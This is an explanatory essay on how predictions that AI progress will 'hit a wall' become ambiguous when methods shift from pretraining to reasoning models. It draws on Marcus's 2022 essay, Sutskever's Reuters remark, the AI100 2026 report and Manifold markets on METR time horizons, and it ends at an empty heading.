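# Writing AI stall predictions that a paradigm shift cannot rescue or refute

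## What does it mean for a change of method to rescue or refute a stall prediction?

A stall prediction is a claim that progress in artificial intelligence will stop, or slow greatly, by a stated date. People usually say that AI will "hit a wall", a phrase familiar from a 2022 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. When the date arrives, people often disagree about whether the prediction came true, even when they agree about the facts. A common cause is that the prediction never specified whether it was about one way of building AI systems or about what AI systems can do, however people build them. If the main way of building them changes before the date (a paradigm shift), the prediction can be true on one reading and false on the other.

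### How developers build language models

Most current stall forecasts are about large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that turns a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next piece of text. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they have the network predict what comes next throughout an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but does not yet follow instructions well.

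The next stage is post-training, particularly reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely and others less likely. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

Developers can also use more computation while the model answers. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length, writing out intermediate steps before answering. The first prominent one was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. For most of the decade before that, capability gains had come largely from bigger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use. This paradigm shift underlies most of the recent arguments about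 whether AI progress has hit a wall.

Developers had a specific reason to expect bigger runs to pay off, namely scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's error to the inputs that went into it, such as computing power and data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They then measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. Loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually came next. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, the loss $L$ followed a simple curve in the computation $C$ spent on training:

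$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here $C_c$ is a fitted constant. The loss falls predictably as computation grows, but slowly, because the exponent is small. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89, which is a cut of 11%. Cutting the loss by another 11% takes ten times as much computation again. Halving it takes $2^{20}$, or roughly a million, times the computation. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the largest sizes they tried, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

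A curve like this can correctly be called either steady progress or steeply diminishing returns. A drop in loss also may not produce a change that users would notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that scaling laws are regularities rather than guarantees, that they may fail beyond the range where anyone has tested them, and that they predict technical measures, not usefulness.

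### Method claims and outcome claims

A method claim is a prediction about what one technique will yield, such as "making pretraining runs ten times larger will stop producing noticeably better models". An outcome claim is a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do, regardless of the technique used, such as "in 2030 no AI system will be able to carry out a month-long software project on its own".

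Technology forecasters used a similar distinction well before language models. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes trend extrapolation, which extends the past growth of a capability, such as computer processing power. It also describes fitting S-curves to judge when a particular technology is nearing maturity and likely to be replaced by a new one. A capability can keep rising while one technology's S-curve flattens. The encyclopedia entry *Forecasting, Technological* describes an "envelope curve", the longer line formed by the S-curves of successive generations. The envelope keeps rising only if somebody develops the next generation in time, and a plot of past generations cannot establish that somebody will.

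A method can stall or not, and so can outcomes, which gives four possible situations. In the table, the method is pretraining.

| | Outcomes keep improving | Outcomes stall |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining keeps yielding gains** | Each larger pretraining run gives a more capable model. | Prediction error keeps falling on schedule, but the models become no better at any task people care about. |
| **Pretraining stalls** | Larger pretraining runs add little, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning give more capable models. | Larger pretraining runs add little, nothing takes over, and the models of 2030 can do about what those of 2025 could. |

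The top left roughly describes language models up to 2024, and the standard example of the bottom left is what happened next. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and press leaks suggested the same trend at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sceptics took this as a sign that deep learning as a whole was stalling. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, replied that pretraining was only one part of the process and post-training and reasoning were still delivering gains. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* compares the situation to the car industry about fifteen years earlier, when the environmental gains from better combustion engines were slowing just as the first hybrids and electric cars reached the market.

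Clear examples of the top right are harder to find. The nearest is GPT-4.5, a large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 and later discontinued, although its technical improvements were consistent with scaling laws. It is evidence that loss can fall without a matching gain in commercial value. But it is only one product, and there was no general stall in outcomes, since GPT-5 beat it on a range of benchmarks (standard tests) within months, probably with less training computation.

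GPT-4.5 is evidence against the claim that "pretraining has plateaued" if the claim means that loss stopped falling as the formula predicts, but evidence for it if the claim means that the extra computation no longer added enough usefulness to justify its cost. A method claim therefore needs a stated measure just as much as an outcome claim does.

For the bottom right there is a scenario rather than a case. The OECD, in work for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew up four scenarios for 2030, one of which has progress stalling. Its historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. (Even this depends on wording. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so the typical airliner stalled in 1960 and the fastest one did not.)

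### How a change of method lets both sides off

Suppose that in early 2024 a sceptic writes "AI will hit a wall by 2026". In July 2025, reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Readers tell the sceptic that the forecast failed. The sceptic replies that it was only about pretraining, and can quote Sutskever in support. The change of method has rescued the forecast, because the sceptic now treats what most readers took for a claim about the table's columns as a claim about its rows.

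An optimist can make the same move in the other direction. Suppose one argued in 2023 that ever larger pretraining runs would carry AI forward. When the returns from those runs disappoint, the optimist points to o1 and says there was never a wall. That may be a fair reply to someone who predicted a stall in outcomes. But it doesn't refute a sceptic who correctly predicted that pretraining would flatten, and it drops the optimist's own claim about pretraining without acknowledging the change.

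Neither person has to be dishonest. People forget exactly what they had in mind, and they can't recover it from the sentence, which fits both readings equally well. An excuse is always available, because a sceptic can attribute any later gain to a new method and an optimist can answer any flat stretch by saying that one is coming.

The two readings also deserve different probabilities, so the distinction matters even when nobody is making excuses. An outcome stall normally requires the current method to flatten and every replacement to fail too, including replacements nobody has thought of yet. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 70% chance that pretraining flattens by some date and, if it does, a 30% chance that nothing takes over. The forecaster should then give the method claim 70% and the outcome claim $0.7 \times 0.3$, or 21%, plus whatever small chance they give to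 the top right of the table. Asked whether AI will hit a wall, this forecaster could honestly answer "probably" or "probably not", depending on which claim they took the question to be about.

### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters outside AI have developed habits for dealing with this kind of problem. A forecasting question asks about a future event in a form that people can answer with a probability and later check. Metaculus, a website that collects such probabilities from the public, considers "When will the United States collapse?" a poor question and contrasts it with one about the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. A question's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide its answer. They define the terms, specify which source counts and cover awkward cases. Metaculus also asks for fallback criteria in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*,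 in case a data source stops publishing.

Vague criteria can make a bet hard to resolve even when its subject is far more concrete than AI progress. Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat, grown from animal cells, at a menu price under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear how the bet should resolve because the wording did not settle what counted as "regularly" selling something or as a restaurant. An arbiter had to tighten the terms.

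The clarity test, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard described in *Decision Analysis* (1988), catches many of these faults in advance. A question passes if a clairvoyant who can see every future newspaper and instrument reading, but who exercises no judgement, could answer it without first asking what it meant. Metaculus, which names the test after the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asks its question writers to pass it. One of its examples of a question that fails is "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?", because governments now seldom declare war and prefer to speak of "special military operations". Metaculus suggests breaking a vague question into several specific ones that anyone can check.

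"AI will hit a wall by 2026" fails badly. A clairvoyant would know about Sutskever's remark, the fate of GPT-4.5 and the Olympiad results, along with everything since, and would still have to come back with questions:

- What is "AI" here? It could mean pretraining, language models, deep learning or any machine that does the job. Reasoning models are a departure from pretraining alone, but they are still deep learning, so the choice can flip the answer.
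- Which systems count? A company may hold a stronger model that it has not released.
- What is a wall? It might be no improvement at all, or a marked slowdown, or improvement that falls short of what investors had hoped for.
- Improvement in what: loss, examination scores, the length of job a system can finish, revenue?
- Does "by 2026" run out on the first day of the year or the last? And must the wall merely have begun by then, or must it have lasted long enough for people to recognise it?
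- Does it count if progress slows because the money ran out? A collapse in investment and a failure of the technology would look much the same on a chart of results.
- Who decides, from which source, and what happens if that source disappears?

Passing the test is necessary but not enough, because a question can be clear and still miss what its author wanted to know. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for technical forecasters, lists "spurious resolutions" alongside ambiguity among the common failures. A clairvoyant could easily answer "Will any model score higher on this test in December than in January?" But if the best models already score 99%, a "no" would reveal very little about AI.

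The main candidates for the missing yardstick are the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) published by the research group Epoch AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a time horizon for each model tested: the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. The ECI gives each model a single score based on its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the score using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that does not consider how much computation went into the model. Both measures apply to a model whatever technique produced it, so they suit claims about outcomes, but a forecaster whose doubts are about pretraining needs a measure that isolates pretraining.

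## Why could nobody agree whether deep learning had hit a wall?

Public arguments about an AI wall mostly go back to a few sentences, which people on both sides have since shortened and reworded. The original wording matters, because a change as small as "AI" for "deep learning" can reverse the verdict. (Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks.)

### Gary Marcus's essay of March 2022

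Marcus, now a professor emeritus at New York University, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) in the science magazine Nautilus when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the best-known language model. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" and that we were perhaps approaching diminishing returns. He cited research on models larger than GPT-3, in which scaling had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

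Scaling laws did not reassure him, because he thought predicting words was a poor stand-in for comprehension. He also warned that the laws might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He proposed hybrid or "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of ordinary software.

Most of the text supports reading the essay as a claim about method, that making deep-learning models bigger is bringing smaller and smaller gains, at least on truthfulness and reasoning. The reading about outcomes, that AI is about to stop improving, comes from the title and the line under it. That line is a question about what it would take for AI "to make real progress", which implies that AI was not making any.

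Neither reading has a date, a measure or a threshold, and "may" and "perhaps" weaken the claim further. The essay opens with a prediction that was easier to check because it had a date. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Five years later, Marcus checked the prediction and wrote that deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. But Hinton's prediction, as Marcus quotes it, was about who does the job better, and it didn't specify a measure. Marcus judged it by whether radiologists had been replaced, and a system could read scans better than any radiologist without replacing one.

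### The mockery, and what it was aimed at

The ridicule started well before GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mocked the essay by asking for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Marcus recalled in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, a March 2024 report card on the essay, that this happened about a month after the essay appeared, just after OpenAI had released a version of its image generator DALL-E. Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, wrote that "AI" was not hitting a wall and that cars with AI-powered driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. Marcus (2025) quotes both remarks in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, a commentary for Fortune.

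LeCun had replaced "deep learning" in the title with "AI". Marcus's critics were responding to the title rather than to the text he was defending. An impressive image generator is good evidence that AI is progressing, but it has little bearing on whether larger language models become more truthful.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a more serious problem for Marcus. One reader of his newsletter contrasted its advance over GPT-3 with the essay's title. GPT-4 also counts against the method reading, because it came from the approach that was supposed to be faltering. Marcus later called it "one more huge advance" and said he had been agnostic in 2022 about how many more leaps there would be. By his account, OpenAI was demonstrating GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August 2022, five months after the essay. So if "already running into scaling limits" means that the next big scale-up would disappoint,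 the claim was wrong.

The optimists of the time were no more careful. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" and then listed the remaining work, which included making models bigger, safer and more efficient. Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Unlike de Freitas's claim, Musk's has a date, but it has no test of "smarter", so people can argue indefinitely about whether it came true.

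### How Marcus scored himself

In his March 2024 report card, Marcus graded about twenty lines from the essay, usually as "still true" or "pending" and never as "false". He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" since 2022, but said the essay was about the obstacles to general intelligence and why scaling would not be enough to overcome them.

Many of the lines describe faults, for example that deep-learning systems make stupid errors or fabricate authoritative-sounding nonsense. "Still true" then means only that the fault has not disappeared, so a line would still be true even if a developer eliminated nine errors in ten. The selection also leaves out the sentence about scaling limits, which is closest to the title. In the nearest entry, Marcus notes that several prominent people, including Altman, had recognised that a plateau might be coming. But if a plateau was still only a possibility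 in 2024, deep learning had not reached it in 2022. Marcus said he would change little in the essay apart from updating the examples and slightly softening the title.

In November 2024, Marcus went further. The trade publication The Information had reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, was a smaller improvement than its predecessors had been, and in *CONFIRMED* he took this as proof that large language models had reached diminishing returns. He now described the essay's central argument as the claim that pure scaling would not solve hallucinations (a model's confident inventions) or abstraction. This paraphrase is reasonable, since the essay discusses hallucinations under "truthfulness", though it never uses the word. But the essay doesn't predict how often a larger model would make things up.

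Early in 2025, Marcus claimed vindication on five points in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*. He argued that developers had needed new techniques, as he had said they would, and that hallucinations and reasoning errors persisted. He conceded that his earlier essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work", referring to an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. In most other respects, he judged the essay "bang on".

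Across these posts the claim itself changes:

| Date | The claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Deep learning may already be running into scaling limits. | A large, broad gain from the next scale-up, which GPT-4 supplied |
| March 2024 | Scaling will not be enough for general intelligence. | A generally intelligent system that owes everything to scaling |
| November 2024 | Pure scaling will not solve hallucinations or abstraction. | A model built by pure scaling that stops inventing things and handles abstraction |
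| Early 2025 | Pure scaling of language models will not bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), and new techniques will be needed. | AGI from a bigger language model with no new technique |

The later versions are easier to defend, and I don't think that is because the evidence got better.

They are also much harder to test. Leading developers no longer rely on pretraining alone, so nobody will run the experiment that could prove Marcus wrong about it.

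The word "pure" makes the prediction that "pure scaling will fail" hard to test. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told TIME that developers have to find different innovations at every tenfold increase in scale, and that this doesn't mean AI progress will slow overall. If he is right, no large training run, including GPT-4's, was ever pure scaling, so the prediction can't be proved wrong. To make it testable, Marcus would have had to list in advance which changes count as new techniques and which are routine engineering.

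The term "neurosymbolic" has a similar problem. Marcus counts R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a win for neurosymbolic methods because its developers used a rule-based system to reward correct answers. His meaning was already broad in 2022, when he called the Go-playing program AlphaGo a hybrid in the essay. But AlphaGo uses symbolic methods to search through possible moves while it plays, whereas R1's developers used rules only in training, to mark answers, and the finished model is a neural network. A sceptic and an optimist could therefore agree on every detail of R1 and still disagree about whether it vindicates the essay.

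Marcus deserves some credit for saying in 2022 that scaling laws might not hold forever, that they measured the wrong thing, and that the field would need more than bigger models. By late 2024, prominent people in the industry were saying much the same. But because his prediction had no date, nobody can settle whether he was right early or was wrong in 2022 and got lucky later.

He did have an outcome measure. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he described a "comprehension challenge" he had proposed in 2014, in which an AI system watches a new film and answers questions about why the characters acted as they did or why a line is funny. He thought current models were nowhere near as reliable at this as the average person (Hoffmann, *'Not on the Best Path'*). If he had added a set of films, a pass mark and a year, this would have been a forecast about what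 AI can do by any method.

### From capability to money

Marcus had already predicted the "likely financial collapse of the Generative AI bubble" in the subtitle of *CONFIRMED*. He reasoned that if scaling stops improving models much, every company ends up with about the same model. Language models then become a commodity, price wars keep revenue low, chips stay expensive, and investors eventually notice. In the Fortune piece three months later, he told readers to expect a major correction, "possibly soon".

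Each step in that argument can fail separately. Companies can fight a price war while all their models are improving quickly. Investors can lose patience with a technology that is still improving, or keep funding one that isn't. Neither a market crash nor a boom would therefore show whether the 2022 essay was right. Marcus said he had not really spelled out the point about crowding and price competition until 2023 and 2024.

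The evidence in the Fortune piece is similarly mixed. Marcus listed the payments company Klarna's retreat from its all-in bet on AI, the cancellation of the Humane AI Pin, a wearable gadget, and the errors of Grok 3, a model from Musk's company xAI. The first two are about products. Grok 3 is relevant to scaling, because it reportedly used 15 times the computing power of Grok 2 and still got basic facts wrong. But if all the extra computation went into pretraining, the 2020 scaling law would have predicted that the loss would be multiplied by only $15^{-0.05}$, or about 0.87, a cut of 13%. A model with 13% less loss will still make plenty of mistakes. Grok 3's errors count against anyone who promised that scale would remove them, but they don't show that loss had stopped falling as the law predicts.

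The financial forecast also doesn't specify which share index or company would fall or by how much, and it gives no date beyond "possibly soon."

### What Ilya Sutskever told Reuters

A remark by Sutskever revived the argument in November 2024, but it reached most people as a paraphrase. Reuters reported that he said results from scaling up pretraining "have plateaued", which was the reporters' wording. Garrison Lovely quotes the passage at length in Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?*. In his direct quotes, Sutskever said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling, that everyone was now looking for the next thing, and that "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever."

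The method reading is almost explicit here, since Reuters named pretraining and explained what it was. Nothing in the passage supports the outcome reading, and "scaling the right thing" suggests the opposite. Others made claims about outcomes anyway. The investor Marc Andreessen said that month that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Marcus's headline was about large language models, which include most reasoning models. In *AI's scaling struggles are putting innovation at a crossroads*, EMARKETER inferred a potential slowdown in innovation across the industry from diminishing returns on scaling. Georgetown Law's *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* made a similar inference from a shortage of training data.

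Some people resisted the claim that deep learning had hit a wall. A 20 November column in Advisor Perspectives (2024) argued that a technology usually slows down and then evolves, rather than hitting a brick wall and dying. Marcus had cited comments about Orion by Amir Efrati of The Information as confirmation, but Efrati, looking at the same report, replied that the future seemed to be language models combined with reasoning models, according to The Stack.

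Lovely distinguished most directly between the two claims, writing that people were seeing "returns to scaling up model pretraining are plateauing", not deep learning broadly hitting a wall. In June 2024, he had predicted that the next jump between generations would be much smaller than the one from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and the reports on Orion seemed to support this. OpenAI employees told The Information that the gain was far smaller than the earlier one, and that Orion might not beat previous models at coding.

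Even this comparison reveals little about scaling unless we know how much more computation each model used than its predecessor. Under a scaling law, the size of the gain depends on that multiple. If the multiple was larger from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than from GPT-4 to Orion, the law predicts a smaller jump for Orion. "Plateaued" describes the shape of a curve, but the reports didn't show the curve or say what its axes were.

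Obsolete also contains a fairly cautious forecast about outcomes. Lovely would not bet against AI capabilities continuing to improve, though more slowly than in the dozen years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. He did not say how to measure the pace, but someone with separate growth rates for reasoning models and other models could at least begin to score the forecast.

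CFG, the think tank that also replied to Sutskever's remark, argued that a plateau in pretraining would make the future rate of progress more uncertain, since developers would have to find other ways to turn computation into better models. Even if the plateau is only in pretraining and a replacement is already working, losing a dependable method should raise the probability of an outcome stall somewhat.

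### Was progress slowing in December 2024?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor were more sceptical about the method claim itself. In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor called it premature to declare the death of model scaling, their term for making models, data and training runs bigger. They accepted the reports that companies had trained larger models and not released them, but gave several possible reasons:

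- The training run may have had technical problems, for example in coordinating several data centres.
- The model may have been too small an improvement to be worth releasing.
- The developer may have been spending a long time on fine-tuning to get more out of a disappointing model.

The first of these is not evidence about returns to scale. No one had shown that developers had exhausted their options, either. Readily available text was running out, they wrote, but training on video itself rather than on transcripts might help. Outsiders could not tell whether anyone had tried it.

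They also distrusted the witnesses. Sutskever had a reason to promote scaling while OpenAI was raising money. When he later ran Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with much less capital, he had a reason to say that something else mattered more. Lovely made the same point. These incentives were a good reason to want a published measurement, which Sutskever had not offered, though they didn't make his statements false.

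Their most useful point for forecasters is that reasonable people could disagree about whether progress had already slowed, because capability depends so heavily on how it is measured. In early results, for example, o1 did much better than GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, on mathematics, physics and the law-school admission test, but the gains were smaller in biology and econometrics and negligible in English. On CORE-Bench, their own test of whether an AI agent can reproduce the code published with research papers, the smaller o1-mini scored 24%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older style of model from Anthropic, scored 38%.

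So in December 2024, AI was clearly still improving if judged by mathematics, not improving if judged by English, and apparently getting worse if judged by CORE-Bench. The CORE-Bench result is weak evidence of a limit. Narayanan and colleagues attributed it partly to agent software built for ordinary models, and thought that developers had not yet trained reasoning models with feedback from tools. They thought both problems looked fairly easy to fix. But someone judging a forecast that named only "capabilities" could have reached any of the three conclusions.

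Even friendly readers found the distinction hard to keep. Willison (2024), in his link post *Is AI progress slowing down?*, called the essay the most insightful he had seen on AI in a long time. He summarised it by writing that the lack of a convincing leap since GPT-4 suggested that adding data, parameters and training time was no longer the secret to better models. The essay had left open whether model scaling had ended.

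The Olympiad results and GPT-5 showed within a year that the outcome reading of November 2024 had failed. Marcus and others continued to treat the method reading as confirmed. The Stanford Natural Language Processing group, reading OpenAI's plans in early 2025, called them the final admission that simply scaling up was no longer working as a route to AGI. Whether GPT-4.5, the model OpenAI had developed as Orion, supports that view depends on how one measures it, by loss or by usefulness for the money. A few more words in the Reuters sentence would have settled the matter by specifying what had plateaued, which earlier gain it was being compared with, and how much extra computation had been used.

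### The Stanford AI100 report of November 2026

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report, published on 10 November 2026, lists twelve takeaways. The first credits scaling, meaning the use of ever more computation and data, with the chief advances of the previous five years. It adds that "the scaling paradigm is running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and computation at the time of use. Smith (2026) reproduces the list in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, and Winter (2026) gives the same wording in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Evolved, Entered the Mainstream*, on the website of a co-author's institute.

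This is better drafted than either of the earlier claims because the panel named the method, explained why it was in trouble and identified what was taking over. It does not imply that AI systems will stop improving. The headline of Constantin's (2026) article, *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, leaves out what is taking over, but the article itself explains that the panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

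The panel's claim also differs from the other two. Marcus argued that scaling could not achieve a certain goal, and Reuters reported that its returns had flattened, whereas the AI100 panel described a shortage of inputs. Constantin summarises the constraints by saying that there is too little new, high-quality data and that the computation frontier models need is too expensive. A method can run short of inputs even if its returns have not fallen. People who quote all three as evidence of one wall are combining claims that could each be true or false independently of the others.

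"Scaling" is also ambiguous. The panel's definition includes ever more computation, and reasoning models use a lot of it, both in training and when they answer. On a broad reading, the move to reasoning continues the scaling paradigm, though the panel evidently meant something narrower, close to pretraining. CFG had observed two years earlier that computation might remain as central as before. An optimist could accept every fact in the AI100 sentence and still say that scaling continues.

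Other Stanford publications from the same year make the outcome reading hard to defend. The last of the twelve takeaways calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented, and another lists mathematics and software development among the fields AI is already transforming. Stanford HAI, which also administers AI100, says in *Inside the AI Index* (2026) that AI's capabilities are "advancing quickly" and that people's ability to measure and manage them is advancing more slowly. Sceptics and optimists can both quote the list of takeaways accurately, using the first and the last respectively.

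According to the report, the next five years should be just as surprising if the current pace continues, but it does not predict whether the pace will continue, which is what the two sides disagree about. The financial question is also open. The panel wrote that AI "is not yet paying its way", which is compatible with rapid technical progress. Narayanan and colleagues had argued that the two could be expected together because companies take years to build products around a new capability, and customers take even longer to adopt them.

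Experts have already misjudged the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) announces a talk in which Michael Wooldridge, the panel's chair, would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. That is a reason for caution about new claims that scaling is near its limit, though a method that lasted longer than experts expected can still reach its limit.

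Researchers can check one part of the 2026 statement, that developers are getting more of their gains from reasoning, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already found that they were. The claim about "running into constraints" is much harder to check. An Epoch AI analysis from August 2024 concluded that scaling could continue until 2030, but a company can have enough chips and data to continue and still find the price too high. The panel gave no spending level, dataset size or rate of growth at which scaling would count as constrained, so its claim would fit whether the next AI100 panel, reporting in 2031, found that training budgets had grown tenfold or shrunk.

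## What went wrong when wall claims became markets and bets?

Marcus and his critics could argue for years partly because they hadn't agreed in advance what would settle the matter. Markets and bets require some agreement on that. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if the answer to a question is yes, and the share price serves as the probability of a yes. On Manifold, which hosts the markets below, anyone can write a question, people trade mostly in play money, and the question's author normally decides how it resolves. Private bettors negotiate their own terms, usually for real money.

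Traders in these markets still disagreed about what the rules meant, and one bettor accepted clear rules that didn't measure what he was predicting.

### A wall judged by consensus

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, opened the Manifold market *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall* ("EOY" means end of year) to formalise a question from a tweet by Rob Bensinger. To count, the wall must have arrived by the end of 2025, but Mowshowitz judges the question a year later, which gives measurements and opinion time to catch up. He defined hitting a wall, roughly, as underlying capabilities advancing much more slowly than they did from 2021 to 2023. He excluded economic effects, which avoids the confusion between capability and money in Marcus's later forecasts. He will decide the outcome from his reading of consensus opinion, and will run a poll if he needs one.

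Traders soon disagreed about whether slower but steady gains would count as a wall. One asked whether the market would resolve YES if each new model was better than the last but took much more work and money for a relatively small gain, and what the threshold for "a lot more" was. Another, who had bet on NO, wrote that deep learning wouldn't hit a wall if it kept steadily improving. David Bolin, who had bet on YES, replied that the definition was perfectly consistent with steady improvement at a slower pace. The NO bettor answered that he would call this diminishing returns, not a wall, but granted that the question defined a wall that way.

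Bolin was right about the text, since the rate of progress can fall a lot and still be positive. But the market resolves by consensus, and the people who form that consensus may use the word as his opponent did. Mowshowitz said that a poll would ask about the term "hit a wall" and note how he understood it, so respondents could answer using either meaning. "Greatly" has no number attached either, and one trader who expected a slowdown before the end of 2025 pointed out that people might call it "greatly slowed" or merely "somewhat slowed".

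The title is about deep learning, whereas the definition is about the capabilities of AI systems. If some other technique had taken over in 2025, the question could have resolved one way by its title and the opposite way by its definition. Reasoning models are still deep learning, so this problem never arose. Bolin at least kept the two claims apart. He thought it clear that current methods would not lead to anything amazingly better, and put the chance that new methods would do so at probably below 70%.

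The price was 23% in September 2024, two months before Sutskever's remark to Reuters, and the market runs until the end of 2026. METR's data favour NO. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a re-measurement with more tasks, estimates that the time horizon doubled about every 131 days for the trend from 2023 onwards and about every 89 days for the trend from 2024 onwards. Growth has accelerated, but the time horizon is only one measure of capability, and the market is officially about opinion.

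A smaller market shows that a written rule can make things worse. Manifold's *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall* is about a wall at some point in 2023 to 2025. Its creator promised to compare the best model of 2026 with the best model of 2025, which measures progress after that period. The question will resolve to No if there has been no significant progress, and otherwise to Yes. This is backwards, because taken literally, a year of rapid progress would count as deep learning having hit a wall. The price was 21% when nine people had traded, and we can't tell whether they were betting on the title or on the rule. The creator also said that nobody could define "significant" in advance, because the definition would depend on the best benchmarks of 2026, and ruled out ever cancelling the market.

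### When is a doubling time longer than six months?

Manifold's *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* doesn't use the word "wall". It was a bet on whether the doubling time of METR's time horizon, which METR estimates from agents' success on software tasks, would exceed six months over a period of at least four months before 2026. The market's creator, plex, noted that the doubling time had dropped from about seven months to about four around the end of 2024. The doubling time might drift back up if reasoning models had caused a one-off jump, but it might not if AI was speeding up AI research.

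For this question, plex had not written down how to calculate a doubling time over four months, when only a few models set records in that period. The question otherwise looks good, because it has a number and a deadline, an outside organisation publishes the data, and a change of method does not affect what it measures.

A trader called Usaar33 took it as a growth rate and compared the record-holders at either end. METR had given OpenAI's o3 a time horizon of 92 minutes and GPT-5 one of 137 minutes, according to tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, a running thread about these results. METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the two evaluations 16 April and 7 August 2025, which are 113 days apart. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

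$$\log_2\left(\frac{137}{92}\right) \approx 0.574, \qquad \frac{113 \text{ days}}{0.574} \approx 197 \text{ days per doubling}$$

That is about six and a half months, slower than the threshold. The interval is about nine days short of four months, but extending it to 16 August makes the result even slower, about 212 days, because no model improved on GPT-5 in those nine days. Usaar33 assumed that the market should already resolve YES. Another trader objected that o3 was slightly above the four-month trend line, so any rate measured from o3 would look slow.

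A trader called Mactuary read the question differently. On this reading, if a new model doubles a record less than six months old, the doubling time is still under six months and the four-month clock restarts. GPT-5's 137 minutes was more than double the 56 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in February, so the clock restarted on 7 August.

The creator settled on something close to this on 30 November, a month before the deadline, and apologised for not specifying the mathematics more precisely. The market would resolve YES only if, for four consecutive months, no newly released model doubled the record that stood six months before its release.

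Usaar33's sum and the look-back rule disagree because the sum measures only GPT-5's gain, whereas the rule also credits GPT-5 with o3's earlier one. Between February and August, the record rose by a factor of about 2.4, the product of roughly 1.6 from o3 and 1.5 from GPT-5. Because the rule counts earlier gains, it is slow to register a slowdown. By Mactuary's reckoning, a record could stand for as long as ten months before anyone doubled it and still not produce the four-month gap that a YES requires. This made a YES much harder to get in a market that lasted only until the end of the year.

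The price was 84% in early November, before the ruling, according to an earlier copy of the Manifold page. It later fell to 18%. We can't attribute the whole drop to the ruling, because METR also reported a much stronger result in between. The market had fewer than twenty traders, so its price is weak evidence about AI, but two interpretations that far apart could easily move it.

### Release date or measurement date?

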